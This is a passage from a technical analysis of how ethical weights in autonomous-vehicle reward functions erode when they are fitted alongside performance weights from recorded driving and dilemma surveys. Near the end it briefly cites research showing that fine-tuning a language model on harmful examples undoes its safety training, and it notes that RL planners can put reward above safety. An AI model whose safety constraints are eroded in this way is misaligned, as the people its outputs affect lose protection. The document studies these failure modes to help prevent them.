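The sharpness parameter does not protect against the other performance weights either. Suppose waiting behind the cyclist scores 0.5 on a braking feature and passing scores 0. On the empty road, 99 per cent of drivers avoid an equal amount of needless braking. The fit then gives braking a weight of 9.19 on the scale where p is 4.91 and e is 14.7. Waiting now scores −4.10 and passing close scores −2.45, so the car passes, although e/p is still exactly 3. The ethical weight has a separate trade-off ratio with each performance weight, and holding one ratio constant does not fix the others.

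### Drivers who pass close

Recordings with cyclists in them can be worse than recordings without. Suppose that 80 per cent of the recorded drivers in the example passed close and 20 per cent waited. With e held at 3, the fit gives

0.6p − 0.4 · 3 = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39, so p = 4.31

The ratio is 0.70 and the constraint fails. Including the ethical term in the fit has made p larger. If the engineers had left the term out, they would have found p = 2.31, for a ratio of 1.30. With the term included, p must offset the penalty of 1.2 that e imposes on passing as well as account for the drivers' behaviour.

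In this simple case, the size of e does not affect the outcome. The fit sets the difference between the two scores to whatever matches the drivers' percentages, so the reward ranks passing first whenever more than half of the drivers passed.

Figures from real roads suggest this is a practical concern. Since March 2023, Austrian law has required drivers to leave a cyclist at least 1.5 metres when overtaking in urban areas and 2 metres in rural ones. Fian, Hauger and colleagues (2025), in *A Sensor-Based and GIS-Linked Analysis of Road Characteristics Influencing Lateral Passing Distance*, analysed 11,399 overtaking manoeuvres that volunteers measured with ultrasonic sensors on their bicycles. About 40 per cent of the urban manoeuvres and 19 per cent of the rural ones met the legal distance. The mean distance was 1.44 metres in urban areas and 1.59 metres in rural ones.

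These percentages cannot be used directly in the example. The sensors recorded only drivers who overtook, so the number who waited is unknown, and the share of all encounters that ended in a close pass cannot be calculated. The recordings also start in July 2021, before the law changed, and riders had to press a button to confirm each one, which may have favoured memorable passes. *SenseBike* (Tenbeitel, Arnold and Rettkowski, 2025) describes a device with an automatic trigger, which would avoid the last problem. The Austrian figures still give reason to expect that weights fitted to ordinary overtaking would reproduce many passes closer than the law now allows.

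Drivers pass closely partly because of the road. Fian and colleagues measured a mean passing distance of 1.35 metres on local urban roads and 1.60 metres on regional roads within urban areas, and distances rose slightly with lane width. If the candidate trajectories in a fit include a wide pass that the street had no room for, the fit will wrongly attribute the driver's close pass to a lack of concern.

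Training on considerate drivers does not guarantee a good result either. Suppose 80 per cent of drivers wait behind the cyclist, and 95 per cent choose the faster option on an empty road. If the two kinds of scene are equally common, the fit gives p = 1.55, and the constraint holds with a ratio of 1.94. With nine empty-road scenes for every scene with a cyclist, p rises to 3.53 and the ratio falls to 0.85. The car then passes close to the cyclist, although most of the drivers it learned from waited, because the empty-road scenes dominate the estimate of p. Ordinary driving data probably contain an even higher proportion of empty-road scenes.

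The fitted value of a separate sharpness parameter, β, at least lets engineers see when recorded behaviour contradicts their requirement. With e/p held at 3, no positive β can make passing the more likely choice. If 80 per cent of drivers pass, β therefore falls to its lower limit of zero, at which the model treats drivers as choosing at random, but the planner still waits.

### Recordings without cyclists and the deduction for large weights

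So far the engineers have held e at 3. If they let the computer adjust it along with the other weights, recordings without cyclists can shrink it. When no candidate comes near a cyclist, closeness is zero for all of them, so the recordings contribute nothing to the gradient for e. The only term left is −2λe, from the deduction for large weights, and it always pulls e towards zero.

With λ = 0.01 and a step size of 0.05, plain gradient ascent multiplies the weight at each step by

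1 − 2 · 0.01 · 0.05 = 0.999

The weight shrinks by 0.1 per cent per step. If it starts at 10, it is about 8.2 after 200 steps, and it approaches zero if the computation continues. In the cyclist example, with p at 1, e would fall from 3 to the critical value of 1.5 in 693 steps.

Huang and colleagues used these values of λ and step size, and 200 rounds of training, for their highway fit. They did not use plain gradient ascent, however, but Adam, a method that divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. A weak but steady pull then moves a weight almost as fast as a strong one. With Adam's usual settings, the weight that started at 10 would end up a little under 3 after the same 200 steps. (Their one fixed weight, on collisions, was safe from this because they did not let the fit change it.)

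The amount of erosion therefore depends on when training stops and which optimiser the engineers chose, neither of which has any ethical significance. A weight that has barely moved is no more informative. In *Deep Fictitious Play-Based Potential Differential Games for Learning Human-Like Interaction*, all the global weights started at 1, and the learned weights on safety and efficiency ended between 0.99 and 1.01. The initial value of 1 may have been a good guess, or the data may have done little to constrain these weights, and we can't tell which from the final values alone.

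Rare situations cause a milder version of the same problem. In *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*, the drivers almost always moved at cruising speed, but the planner also had to start from rest and slow down for obstacles. The researchers drew a quarter of their samples from moments below 0.6 metres per second, because the fit would otherwise have had no basis for setting a cost on standing still. Engineers could oversample encounters with cyclists in the same way, though this helps only if the drivers in those encounters behaved acceptably.

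### Features that vary together

In the example, the option with more progress always has more closeness too. If every recorded scene is like this, a fit that learns both weights can determine only the combination 0.6p − 0.4e. For the group of drivers in which 80 per cent passed close, this combination must equal 1.39. The pair p = 2.31 and e = 0 satisfies this condition, and so does p = 4.31 and e = 3. A small penalty on large weights selects the pair with the smallest sum of squares, p = 1.60 and e = −1.07.

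With a negative e, the reward favours closeness to cyclists. It still fits the recorded choices, because in those scenes more closeness always came with more progress. But using it in a planner could be dangerous, because on a wide road, where the car can make the same progress while keeping further away, a negative e would steer it towards the cyclist. If the fit forbids negative weights, as the one for the mobility vehicles does, e ends at zero and the cyclist gets no protection.

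Published fits contain weights with such signs. *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (2026) lists weights fitted to recorded cut-ins, in which one vehicle moves into the lane in front of another. Safety has a weight of 2.000 in the utility of cutting in, but −0.586 in the utility of staying in the lane and −0.344 in the other vehicle's utility. A large gap ought to make cutting in more attractive, but its weight is −0.861, while feasibility has a weight of 1.537. A likely reason is that the features overlap. A large gap presumably also makes a cut-in feasible and safe, so one weight can correct for another. Such weights may predict cut-ins well, but they are a poor guide to how much safety matters to drivers and are unsuitable for use individually in another reward.

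Removing redundant features reduces the problem. The mobility vehicles' planner gives zero weight to four terms describing the relation between the two vehicles, including how far one is ahead of the other, because distance and bearing already determine it. Engineers cannot remove either progress or closeness, because the reward needs both. They need scenes where the two vary separately, such as scenes on roads wide enough to pass a cyclist at a distance.

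### Changes of scale

The effect of a weight depends on the scale of its feature. Huang and colleagues divided every trajectory feature by its largest value in the dataset, so the scale depended on which drivers and scenes the dataset contained. Suppose the engineers in the cyclist example estimate e first, then apply this procedure to new recordings. In these recordings, the largest closeness is 2.5 on the original scale and the largest progress is 1. The closeness becomes 0.04 for waiting and 0.2 for passing. With e = 3 and p = 1, waiting scores 0.28 and passing scores 0.40, so the car passes close. The engineers would have to raise e to 7.5 to keep its old effect.

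The error can also go the other way and make the car needlessly cautious. In both cases the weights look the same as before. In the mobility vehicles' planner, where the scales are explicit, the weight on keeping the right separation is 2.00, and the deviation it multiplies is measured in units of 0.3 metres. Changing the unit to 0.6 metres while keeping the weight at 2.00 would halve the weight's influence.

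### Progress that adds up over time

The example has so far compared single steps, but a planner adds up rewards over several. Suppose the car that passes close is clear of the cyclist after one step and then makes 1.0 progress per step with zero closeness, while the waiting car continues as before. The weights are again e = 3 and p = 1, and the discount factor is 0.9.

A planner that looks one step ahead waits, because waiting is worth 0.1 and passing is worth −0.5. Over two steps, passing is worth −0.5 + 0.9 · 1.0 = 0.40 and waiting is worth 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.19, so the car passes close. It incurs the penalty for the close pass once but keeps earning reward for progress. Over three steps, passing is worth 1.21 and waiting is worth 0.27.

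Extending the planning horizon can therefore break a constraint without any change to the weights. De Moura and colleagues found that planning one step further ahead prevented a crash, so engineers may have good safety reasons to extend the horizon. Li, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, describe the general hazard that a planner trained by reinforcement learning may sometimes prioritize the overall reward over safety, especially when it has several objectives.

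Fits to short recordings do not reveal this. The weights for the mobility vehicles were fitted by comparing candidates at single instants, three seconds ahead. Such a fit could not detect effects that build up over a whole run, such as the two vehicles swapping sides or spinning in place, so the developers ran the planner with several weights changed from their fitted values. This was sensible, but any such manual change can also alter a trade-off ratio.

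### Where the ethical weight itself changes

For each of these causes, the table gives the ethical weight after the constraint has failed in the example.

| Cause | Ethical weight e | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent drivers on an empty road | Still 3 | p rose from 1 to 4.91 |
| Strong dislike of braking, with e/p held at 3 | Still 3, relative to p = 1 | The weight on braking |
| Drivers who pass close, with e held fixed | Still 3 | p rose to 4.31 |
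| No cyclists in the data, with e learnable | Falls towards 0 | Nothing |
| Progress and closeness always vary together, with e learnable | −1.07 | p became 1.60 |
| Closeness rescaled | Still 3 | The values of the feature |
| Longer planning horizon | Still 3 | The number of progress rewards that count |

Holding e fixed prevents only the two failures in which e is learnable. In the other five, an engineer who compares the ethical weights before and after a fit would find nothing wrong.

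### Would a very large ethical weight solve the problem?

Engineers can make e large enough to outweigh the performance weight in a single comparison between waiting and passing, but they have to know p first, because e must exceed 1.5p. An e of 5 is ample when p is 1 and too small when p is 4.91, where the threshold is 7.36.

Raising the ethical weight e before the fit does not help if most drivers passed close. With e = 30, the fit to those drivers gives a performance weight p of 22.3, so e/p is 1.34. With e = 300, it gives p = 202.3, so e/p is 1.48. The ratio approaches 1.5 but never reaches it, because p rises along with e.

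If the engineers instead raise e after the fit, they run into an upper limit. The car can also stop, which scores 0 because there is no progress and no closeness. Waiting (following the cyclist slowly) scores higher than stopping only if 0.4p > 0.1e, so e/p has to be below 4. The acceptable range for e is 1.5 to 4 when p is 1, and 7.36 to 19.6 when p is 4.91. An e of 10 therefore produces the required behaviour when p is 4.91 but makes the car stop when p is 1.

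The same limit applies to other planners. In the reward for the mobility vehicles, progress is the only positive term, and without it the vehicle could satisfy every other term by standing still. Li and colleagues warn of a related failure in reinforcement learning, where combining safety rewards with rewards for seemingly desirable manoeuvres can leave a vehicle permanently following others at low speed. Engineers can add a penalty for standing still, as de Moura and colleagues did with c_eta, but they then have to balance the ethical weight against one more hand-set number.

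The number of people nearby also matters, because the 2023 reward adds a proximity penalty for every road user. If the car is moving slowly along a street with five people around it, each at a closeness of 0.1, continuing scores 0.4p − 0.5e, so the car stops unless e/p is below 0.8. Waiting behind the lone cyclist requires a ratio above 1.5, so no single ratio can make the car wait there and keep moving here.

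When the planner looks far enough ahead, raising e can favor passing over waiting. In the version of the example with several steps and p = 1, the car waits only if e is above 1.5 when the planner looks one step ahead, 3.7 for two steps, 7.1 for three and 89 for six. From seven steps on, no value of e makes the car wait. The waiting car collects a closeness of 0.1 at every step, and by then the discounted total is 0.52, more than the 0.5 for passing close once, so a larger e penalizes waiting more than passing. To get the car to wait, the engineers would have to change how the reward measures closeness, for example by counting none at a safe following distance.

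## Fitting the ethical weights from selected dilemma cases

In the cyclist example, the ethical weight had to stay between two limits. The car passed too close when the weight was below the lower limit and stopped in the road when it was above the upper one. An ethical fit derives such limits from required choices. For each scenario, the engineers list the vehicle's options, the harm or risk each option brings to the people involved, and the option the vehicle must prefer. The fit then finds the weights that rank every required option first, and there is usually a range of them.

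### From required choices to a region of weights

When the score is a weighted sum, a required choice gives one inequality for each option that people rejected:

w · f(required) ≥ w · f(rejected) + m

Here w is the list of weights, f is the list of an option's features, and m is a margin that keeps the ranking from changing when an estimate of harm is slightly wrong. Doubling every weight would double the difference between the two scores, so the margin is meaningful only if the engineers fix the scale of the weights, for example by setting one weight to 1.

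The following invented cases use the rule that Evans and colleagues proposed for dilemmas, which is to select the action with the smallest weighted sum of expected harm. Harm to the passengers has weight 1, harm to the pedestrian has weight a, and harm to the cyclist has weight b.

| Case | Required option | Rejected option | Inequality (no margin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hit a wall (harm of 6 to passengers) | Hit a pedestrian (harm of 4) | 4a > 6, so a > 1.5 |
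| 2 | Hit a pedestrian (4) | Hit a wall (12 to passengers) | 4a < 12, so a < 3 |
| 3 | Hit a pedestrian (4) | Hit a cyclist (5) | 5b > 4a, so b > 0.8a |
| 4 | Hit a cyclist (5) | Hit a wall (10 to passengers) | 5b < 10, so b < 2 |

Each inequality rules out the points on one side of a straight line in the (a, b) plane. The remaining points form a triangle with corners at (1.5, 1.2), (1.5, 2) and (2.5, 2). Any point inside this admissible region reproduces all four choices. Case 2 is redundant because cases 3 and 4 together already keep a below 2.5. Adding a margin m shrinks the triangle from all three sides. At m = 1.33 only the point a = 1.83, b = 1.73 is left, and with a larger margin there is no solution. This point is a sensible choice if the engineers need a single pair of weights, since it tolerates the largest errors in the estimated harms.

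Some sets of required choices cannot be reproduced by any single weight. In the published example of risk-averse altruism, the vehicle drove into the wall at 7.5 metres per second and into the pedestrian at 15. Suppose an engineer treats each outcome as certain and tries to reproduce both choices with one pedestrian weight, a, keeping the passenger weight at 1. Evans and colleagues give harms at the lower speed of 5.63 to the pedestrian and 6.07 to the passengers, so the vehicle chooses the wall only if 5.63a > 6.07, or a > 1.08. At the higher speed the harms are 15.71 and 15.80, so it chooses the pedestrian only if 15.71a < 15.80, or a < 1.01, which is incompatible with the first condition.

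The conflict arises because the faster impact multiplies both harms by similar factors, so a weighted sum compares them in almost the same way at either speed. The altruistic profile has a threshold for severe injury, which the sum lacks. The engineer can give up one of the two choices or add a feature. With a = 1.5, for example, an extra penalty of at least 7.8 for severe injury to passengers would reproduce both choices. Finding such a conflict is useful because people must then decide whether they contradicted themselves or cared about something that the features leave out.

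Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, applied this geometry to a survey. The planner distributes risk by three principles: reduce the total, keep it equal, and reduce the greatest possible harm however unlikely it is. Their weights add up to 1, so the possible combinations form a triangle. Each of nine questions offered two options with different collision probabilities and harms for two unnamed people. Each answer implied an inequality between the weights, which ruled out part of the triangle. In one question, option A was 0.4 worse on total risk and 0.4 better on greatest harm, so anyone who chose A must give greatest harm more weight than total risk. Geisslinger took the centre of the region that remained after all nine answers. If the answers conflicted, Geisslinger chose the weights that minimised the summed distance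 to the violated inequalities.

Geisslinger excluded participants who had answered any question in under two seconds, which left 247 of 273. The model reproduced all nine answers for 80.6 per cent of those remaining, compared with about 7 per cent for random answers. The three principles thus describe most people's choices well, at least in abstract questions put to a group of mainly young German men. Participants' weights differed widely, averaging 53.5 per cent for total risk, 34.7 for greatest harm and 11.7 for equality. With these average weights, the planner would choose option B in the question above, which divided participants. Geisslinger calls the average a compromise and suggests that anyone seeking consensus should ask people whether they could accept a given setting.

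### Where the required choices come from

Evans and colleagues proposed building the selected cases from standards that specify which types of collision are allowed or forbidden in which road environments. Anyone can inspect and dispute a written standard before an engineer turns it into numbers. Evans and colleagues did not draft one, but their contractarian rule for dilemma cases includes two restrictions that could go into it. The vehicle must follow the traffic code, and it must not endanger people who had no part in creating the situation, so it may never drive on the pavement.

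No finite weight can reproduce an absolute ban of this kind, because a severe enough harm to the passengers would outweigh it. If hitting someone on the pavement causes a harm of 4 and staying on the road causes the passengers a harm of 12, the person's weight must exceed 3 to keep the car on the road. If the harm to the passengers is 20, the weight must exceed 5. A standard would have to specify the worst harm to be considered, or the engineers would have to enforce the ban by some other means.

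#### Choice experiments

A sample of the public can replace the committee. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, recruited 89 people at a Dutch university, 78 per cent of them students, and analysed the answers of 87. Each person judged 24 of 30 scenarios, choosing one of two actions or neither. A short text described the actions by six attributes: physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the situation, the victim's stage of life, the legality of the vehicle's action, and environmental harm.

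Gros and colleagues estimated the weights with a multinomial logit model, which has the same form as the maximum-entropy model of driving, with the attribute levels as features and their coefficients as weights. In scenarios with serious injury or death, a severe traffic violation had a coefficient of −1.87. Since exp(1.87) is about 6.5, the model predicts that people are about 6.5 times as likely to choose a fully legal action as one that differs only in being a severe violation. The fit still has a solution when answers contradict each other, but the coefficients shrink toward zero because choices that cancel out look like randomness.

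To test the model, Gros and colleagues divided the data into five parts and predicted the choices in each part with weights fitted to the other four. The model predicted 63.8 per cent of the choices between the two actions correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy in the five parts ranged from 57.5 to 66.6 per cent. Part of the shortfall comes from disagreement among the participants, which no single set of weights can remove. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.29. If participants chose the two options about equally often, even a model that always predicted the majority's choice would be right at most about 77 per cent of the time.

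The accuracy figure does not cover the whole model. When one option involves serious injury or death and the other does not, a fixed rule selects the less harmful one before any weights are applied. Gros and colleagues based this rule on a pilot study, but the main experiment did not test it because none of its scenarios mixed the two levels of harm. The figure also comes from a simplified model. The full version, which produced the −1.87, had 23 coefficients for the critical scenarios and 25 for the others. The data could barely separate many of these, and Gros and colleagues reduced each set to about 14 before the accuracy test.

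#### Preference labels

Another way to collect judgements is to show people two courses of action and ask which is better. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) did this for 200 scenarios set just before a collision, in which the vehicle could keep its course or swerve left or right. A codebook specified the correct action under two moral theories. The utilitarian action was whichever caused the fewest pedestrian casualties. The Kantian action was always to keep course, because swerving into someone to save others would use that person as a means.

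Two raters with no training in ethics compared pairs of trajectories, and a Bradley-Terry model converted their preferences into a reward R:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

This is the logit model for two options. Here, R is a single learned score for a situation and an action, so engineers cannot get a separate weight for each road user from it.

Mbrice and colleagues combined this reward, at a weight of 0.7, with a basic safety reward at 0.3. The resulting policy took the utilitarian action in 42.5 per cent of the test scenarios. When they trained directly on a reward from the simulated environment instead of using raters, accuracy peaked at 90.3 per cent. Swerving left was correct in half of the 200 scenarios, so a policy that always swerved left would probably have beaten the one trained on human preferences. The Kantian policy learned its task reliably, but the correct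 answer was always the same, so Mbrice and colleagues treat this task as a check on the training procedure. The result is not evidence that Kantian ethics is easier to learn than utilitarian ethics.

They explain the utilitarian result by saying that the raters preferred self-sacrifice or inaction to minimising casualties, and that the policy learned this preference faithfully. But the policy still swerved right and never left, and neither preference would by itself favour one direction. They also report that the learned reward overfitted to noise in the preferences. The accuracy figures compare the policy with the codebook, not with the raters' own judgements, so they cannot distinguish the raters' moral disagreement with the codebook from a failure to fit the raters' preferences.

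#### Pass-or-fail tests

Many developers already specify desired behaviour as automated tests in set scenarios. *Test-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Scenario-Based Testing* (Fischer, Werling and colleagues, Karlsruhe and BMW) used the outcomes of such tests to fit a planner's cost function. Each test computes a number from the planner's trajectory, and the planner passes if the number is zero or more. A test for overtaking cyclists could compute the smallest passing distance minus 1.5 metres, although the study's own tests all involved following another car.

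The method uses Bayesian inference, which here updates the probability of each set of parameters from the test results. It assigns a test with result x the likelihood 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The negative logarithm of this likelihood serves as a penalty, which is 1.31 for missing the threshold by one unit, 0.31 for exceeding it by one, and less than 0.01 for exceeding it by five. Passing one test by a wide margin therefore does little to offset failing another. The computer changes the parameters at random, reruns the planner in every scenario, and tends to keep changes that reduce the total penalty. Tests that still fail gain weight as the search continues. Because the penalties are gradual, the fit can work towards a compromise when no parameters pass every test.

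A test applies to the planner's actual trajectory, unlike an inequality between two fixed options, so it accounts for the planning horizon and how rewards add up.

In simulation, Fischer and colleagues derived tests of distance and speed from 40 trajectories and used half of the trajectories for fitting. On the other half, the planner passed 55 per cent of the tests before fitting and 100 per cent after. They had generated the trajectories with a hand-tuned cost function of the same form, so they knew in advance that suitable weights existed. Recorded traffic was harder. After being fitted to six tests from three scenes, the planner passed 24 of 30 tests from 15 other scenes. Drivers differ, so probably no single set of parameters could have passed them all.

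In one of their demonstrations, the first test required the vehicle to restore a safe distance within four seconds, which it could have done by braking hard. A second test, in another scenario, required it to get close to its target speed, so the fit had to balance the two. A test for leaving enough room around a cyclist would also need to be paired with a speed test, because a vehicle that never moves could meet the cyclist requirement.

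#### Recorded behaviour

Researchers have estimated drivers' consideration for others from recordings, which show what drivers did but contain no required choices. In *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) added a courtesy term to the car's cost function. The term measures how far the car raises another driver's cost above the cost in a reference situation. They fitted its weight by maximum entropy to 100 lane changes on a Californian highway and tested the result on 53 others. With the courtesy term, the planned trajectories were closer to the human ones and left more room for the driver behind.

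The new term also changed the performance weights. With the weight on reaching the target lane at 1 in both fits, the weight on keeping to the target speed fell from 20,800 to 196, and the weight on jerk rose from 580 to 67,000. Engineers who combined the courtesy weight from one fit with the performance weights from the other would get a balance that neither fit supports.

Choosing the reference situation is also a moral judgement. In a simulated encounter with a driver turning right, the courteous car went first when the reference was the car keeping its speed, but gave way when the reference was the car being absent or doing everything it could to help. Sun and colleagues warned that a model of human drivers might not be what a car should optimise, and suggested that designers could set the courtesy weight above the human level. A fitted courtesy weight is a useful point of comparison,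 but somebody still has to decide how much more considerate the car should be.

### How far public opinion should decide

Surveys and preference labels base the weights on the judgements of ordinary people. Evans and colleagues (2020) argued that an ethics policy cannot ignore what the public expects, because automated vehicles can bring their promised benefits only if people accept and use them. They also acknowledged that human choices contain prejudice, ignorance and selfishness, which a vehicle should not copy. Strictly following a moral theory might avoid these faults but produce what the philosopher Derek Leben has called "morally superior robot villains".

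Evans and colleagues responded by separating the influence of harm from that of public opinion. A person's claim to safety depends on the harm they face, and public opinion sets only the strength of that claim, called its valence. This limits the influence of opinion but does not settle which opinions may count.

That question is pressing because the German ethics commission bars distinctions by personal features such as age, and people do make them. In the experiment by Gros and colleagues, the victim's stage of life influenced participants' choices even though they had doubts about using it, and 12 per cent said that a vehicle should never consider it. In reply to the commission's position, Evans and colleagues said that valences could instead depend on the type of road user or their vulnerability. In 2023 they added that a valence should bring in factors such as vulnerability, fairness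 and liability, not measure anyone's popularity. They had also conceded in 2020 that their theory clearly discriminates between potential victims, which most of the guidelines they considered condemn.

Vulnerability does not entirely avoid the problem. Older people are more likely to be seriously injured in a crash, so an accurate measure of vulnerability brings age back in. Evans and colleagues also discuss an example from Noah Goodall, in which a vehicle must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. A vehicle that minimises harm hits the rider with the helmet, which gives riders a reason not to wear one. The harm model in Geisslinger's planner uses coarser categories. It distinguishes protected road users, such as people in cars and lorries, from unprotected ones, such as cyclists and pedestrians, and accounts for mass but not age or gender.

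Respecting the bar also affects data collection. Seeing a victim's age can influence participants' answers, and deleting the age coefficient afterwards doesn't necessarily remove that influence. In the less severe scenarios of Gros and colleagues, the estimated weights for the youngest victims and for severe psychological trauma correlated at 0.77, a sign that the data did not separate them well. Refitting without age could therefore shift part of age's effect to the trauma weight. It would be safer not to show participants the victims' ages.

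With the inequalities, legal and ethical rules can determine which features and choices are permissible, and public judgement can then help select weights from the region that remains. This seems more defensible than using a poll to set the boundaries, especially when the available samples are 87 people from one university, 247 self-selected volunteers and two raters.

### From collisions to ordinary driving

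Even a well-chosen set of dilemma cases cannot determine how much progress the vehicle should give up for safety. Every inequality in the four invented cases compares harm to one person with harm to another, and none includes progress. The cases therefore limit the ratios between the ethical weights but do not constrain the ratio e/p.

Suppose the engineers transfer the cyclist's weight b, which lay between 1.2 and 2, to the everyday reward as w_ETV. Its effect depends on the proximity parameters it multiplies. If these give an ordinary road user an e of 1, and p is also 1, the cyclist's e lies between 1.2 and 2. The car waits behind the cyclist only if e exceeds 1.5, so only some of the admissible weights protect the cyclist. If the proximity parameters are half as large, e lies between 0.6 and 1, and none of the admissible weights protect the cyclist. If they are three times as large, e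 lies between 3.6 and 6, and the car stops in the road if e exceeds 4.

Fitting w_ETV directly with the 2023 reward would yield even less information. Its constant c_col cancels out when the vehicle must choose between two certain collisions, so a required choice shows only which of the two weights must be larger. Dilemma cases could then rank road users but not determine how far apart their weights should be.

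Geisslinger's survey likewise supplied only the balance between the three ethical principles, so Geisslinger had to set the weights on risk, speed and lateral position by hand, using experiments with a baseline planner. Geisslinger still argues for using one set of ethical weights in all situations. The German commission wants vehicles designed so that dilemmas do not arise, and a planner that always distributes risk fairly needs no special mode for them. The survey questions also concern probabilities of harm, so the answers fit everyday risks better than choices between victims who are certain to be harmed would. Applying them to everyday driving still requires a large extrapolation, because an example question used collision probabilities of 80, 70 and 20 per cent, while most of the risks in Geisslinger's driving simulations were close to zero.

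There is some direct evidence that people's priorities change with the stakes. When serious injury or death was involved, Gros and colleagues' participants gave the highest level of environmental harm about a third as much weight as a severe traffic violation (coefficients of −0.60 and −1.87). In the less severe scenarios, they weighted the two about equally (−1.00 and −0.99). A difference in how consistently people chose would change both coefficients by the same factor, so it cannot explain the change in their ratio. The exact figures are uncertain because the estimates overlap. The less severe scenarios were still dilemmas, with outcomes up to a minor injury, so they were closer to a fatal crash than everyday driving is.

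The engineers therefore need required choices from ordinary scenes as well. Both limits on e/p in the cyclist example come from a scene where nobody gets hurt.

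## Fitting in stages and repeating the stages

Suppose the engineers have required choices, some from ordinary scenes, and recordings of people driving. They still have to decide which weights to fit first and whether a later fit may change them.

Evans and colleagues described the procedure in a few sentences. Engineers first fit the expression for w_ETV on specially selected dilemma cases, then fit the performance weights "in iteration with the ethical parameters", which is meant to steer the fit towards values that respect the ethical constraints. Evans and colleagues wrote that this structure prevents the performance weights from cancelling the intended effect of the constraints, but they gave no proof and reported no test.

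They also left most of the procedure open. They named no loss function for either stage, chose no driving dataset and wrote no dilemma cases. They gave no stopping rule and no advice for when the recordings and the constraints disagree. They didn't say whether the ethical weights may change again after the first stage, so the proposal can be read in two ways.

If the ethical weights stay frozen, the procedure is short:

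1. Choose a form for w_ETV and fit it on the selected cases.
2. Hold w_ETV fixed and fit w_lat, w_dir and w_eta to recorded driving.

If the two groups take turns, it becomes a loop:

1. Choose a form for w_ETV and fit it on the selected cases.
2. Hold the ethical weights fixed and fit the performance weights to recorded driving.
3. Hold the performance weights fixed and adjust the ethical weights until the reward ranks every required choice first by a margin m.
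4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the weights stop changing.

The words "in iteration" suit the loop better than freezing, and freezing would not deliver what Evans and colleagues promised. In the cyclist example, e was frozen at 3, but the empty-road fit still lowered the ratio e/p to 0.61, and the car passed close. As a loose parallel from language models, *Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that freezing the network weights most important for safety does little to stop later training on harmful examples from undoing a model's safety training.

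### Alternating on three sets of recordings

The loop can only help if the performance weights affect the result of step 3, and on dilemma cases they don't. In the 2023 reward, a collision that is certain to happen scores only w_ETV · c_col, so the ethical stage would return the same w_ETV however large p had become. Alternating on dilemma cases alone therefore gives the same result as freezing w_ETV. The calculations below use the cyclist scene itself as the required choice.

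With a margin of 0.4, waiting must outscore passing close by at least that much:

0.4e − 0.6p ≥ 0.4, so e ≥ 1.5p + 1

In each ethical stage, the engineers raise e to the smallest value that satisfies this condition, or leave e unchanged if it already does. They start from p = 1 and e = 3 and try three sets of recordings. In the empty-road recordings, 95 per cent of drivers take the faster option. In the contrary recordings, every scene has a cyclist and 80 per cent of drivers pass close. The mixed recordings have nine empty-road scenes for every scene with a cyclist, and 80 per cent of drivers wait behind the cyclist.

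| Round | Empty road: p, then e | Contrary: p, then e | Mixed: p, then e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.91, 8.36 | 4.31, 7.47 | 3.53, 6.30 |
| 2 | 4.91, 8.36 | 7.29, 11.93 | 4.05, 7.08 |
| 3 | 4.91, 8.36 | 10.26, 16.40 | 4.19, 7.29 |

On the empty road, the process settles after one round. No candidate there comes near a cyclist, so the fit gives p = 4.91 whatever e is, and the ethical stage has to adjust e only once. Waiting then scores 1.13 and passing close scores 0.73. Following the cyclist still scores higher than stopping, since e is below the upper limit of 19.6.

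The mixed recordings take longer because each increase in e also changes the best p, but the increases shrink quickly and the weights approach p = 4.25 and e = 7.38. Repeating the stages corrects the close passing that these recordings produced when e was frozen at 3.

With the contrary recordings, the process never settles. From the first ethical stage on, e grows by about 4.47 a round and p by about 2.98. The car waits after every ethical stage and passes close after every performance stage, so its behaviour depends on which stage the engineers ran last.

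Stopping after an ethical stage would at least leave the constraint satisfied, but with each round a smaller error in measured closeness can reverse the ranking, because the weights grow while the margin stays at 0.4. The two options tie at the end of round 1 if the vehicle underestimates the closeness of a pass by 0.054, and by the end of round 3 an error of 0.024 is enough to make them tie.

### Why the weights grow

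The performance stage sets the score advantage of passing close equal to the logarithm of the odds that drivers passed:

0.6p − 0.4e = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39

The ethical stage needs the same quantity to be −0.4 or less. No pair of weights can satisfy both conditions. The performance stage gets what it needs by raising p, and the ethical stage by raising e. Substituting one condition into the other gives the change in e per round:

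e_next = e + (1.39 + 0.4) / 0.4 = e + 4.47

For other recordings of this kind, the logarithm of their own odds replaces 1.39. e stops growing only if that number is −0.4 or lower, which means that at least 60 per cent of drivers waited. If 55 per cent waited, most drivers met the ethical requirement, but e would still grow by 0.50 a round because their preference for waiting was weaker than the margin requires.

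Empty-road scenes can stop the growth because a particular finite value of p fits them best. Suppose one scene in ten has a cyclist and 80 per cent of drivers pass close. The process then settles at p = 8.60 and e = 13.90, and the car waits. But the model describes ordinary driving less accurately, predicting that 99.4 per cent of drivers take the faster option on an empty road, when 95 per cent did. If one scene in eight has a cyclist, the empty-road scenes no longer limit p, and the weights grow without limit.

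The deduction for large weights also makes the process converge. With 35 contrary scenes and λ = 0.01, the values from the highway study by Huang, Wu and Lv, the weights settle at about p = 419 and e = 629, but only after many hundreds of rounds. An error of 0.0006 in measured closeness would then be enough to produce a tie, so these weights give almost no protection. Engineers could easily miss this if they checked only that the computation had converged.

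Another remedy is to limit how far each stage may move. Huang, Hu and colleagues tested this on language models, alternating between examples of safe behaviour and a user's own training data, a tenth of which was harmful. With 500 steps on each, the model's score for harmful output was 46.0. With only 100 steps on safety and 900 on the user's data, it rose to 48.4, and with the proportions reversed it fell to 37.3. They traced the problem to drift, the distance the model moved between one switch and the next, and added a penalty to each stage:

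(ρ/2) · (distance from the weights at the last switch)²

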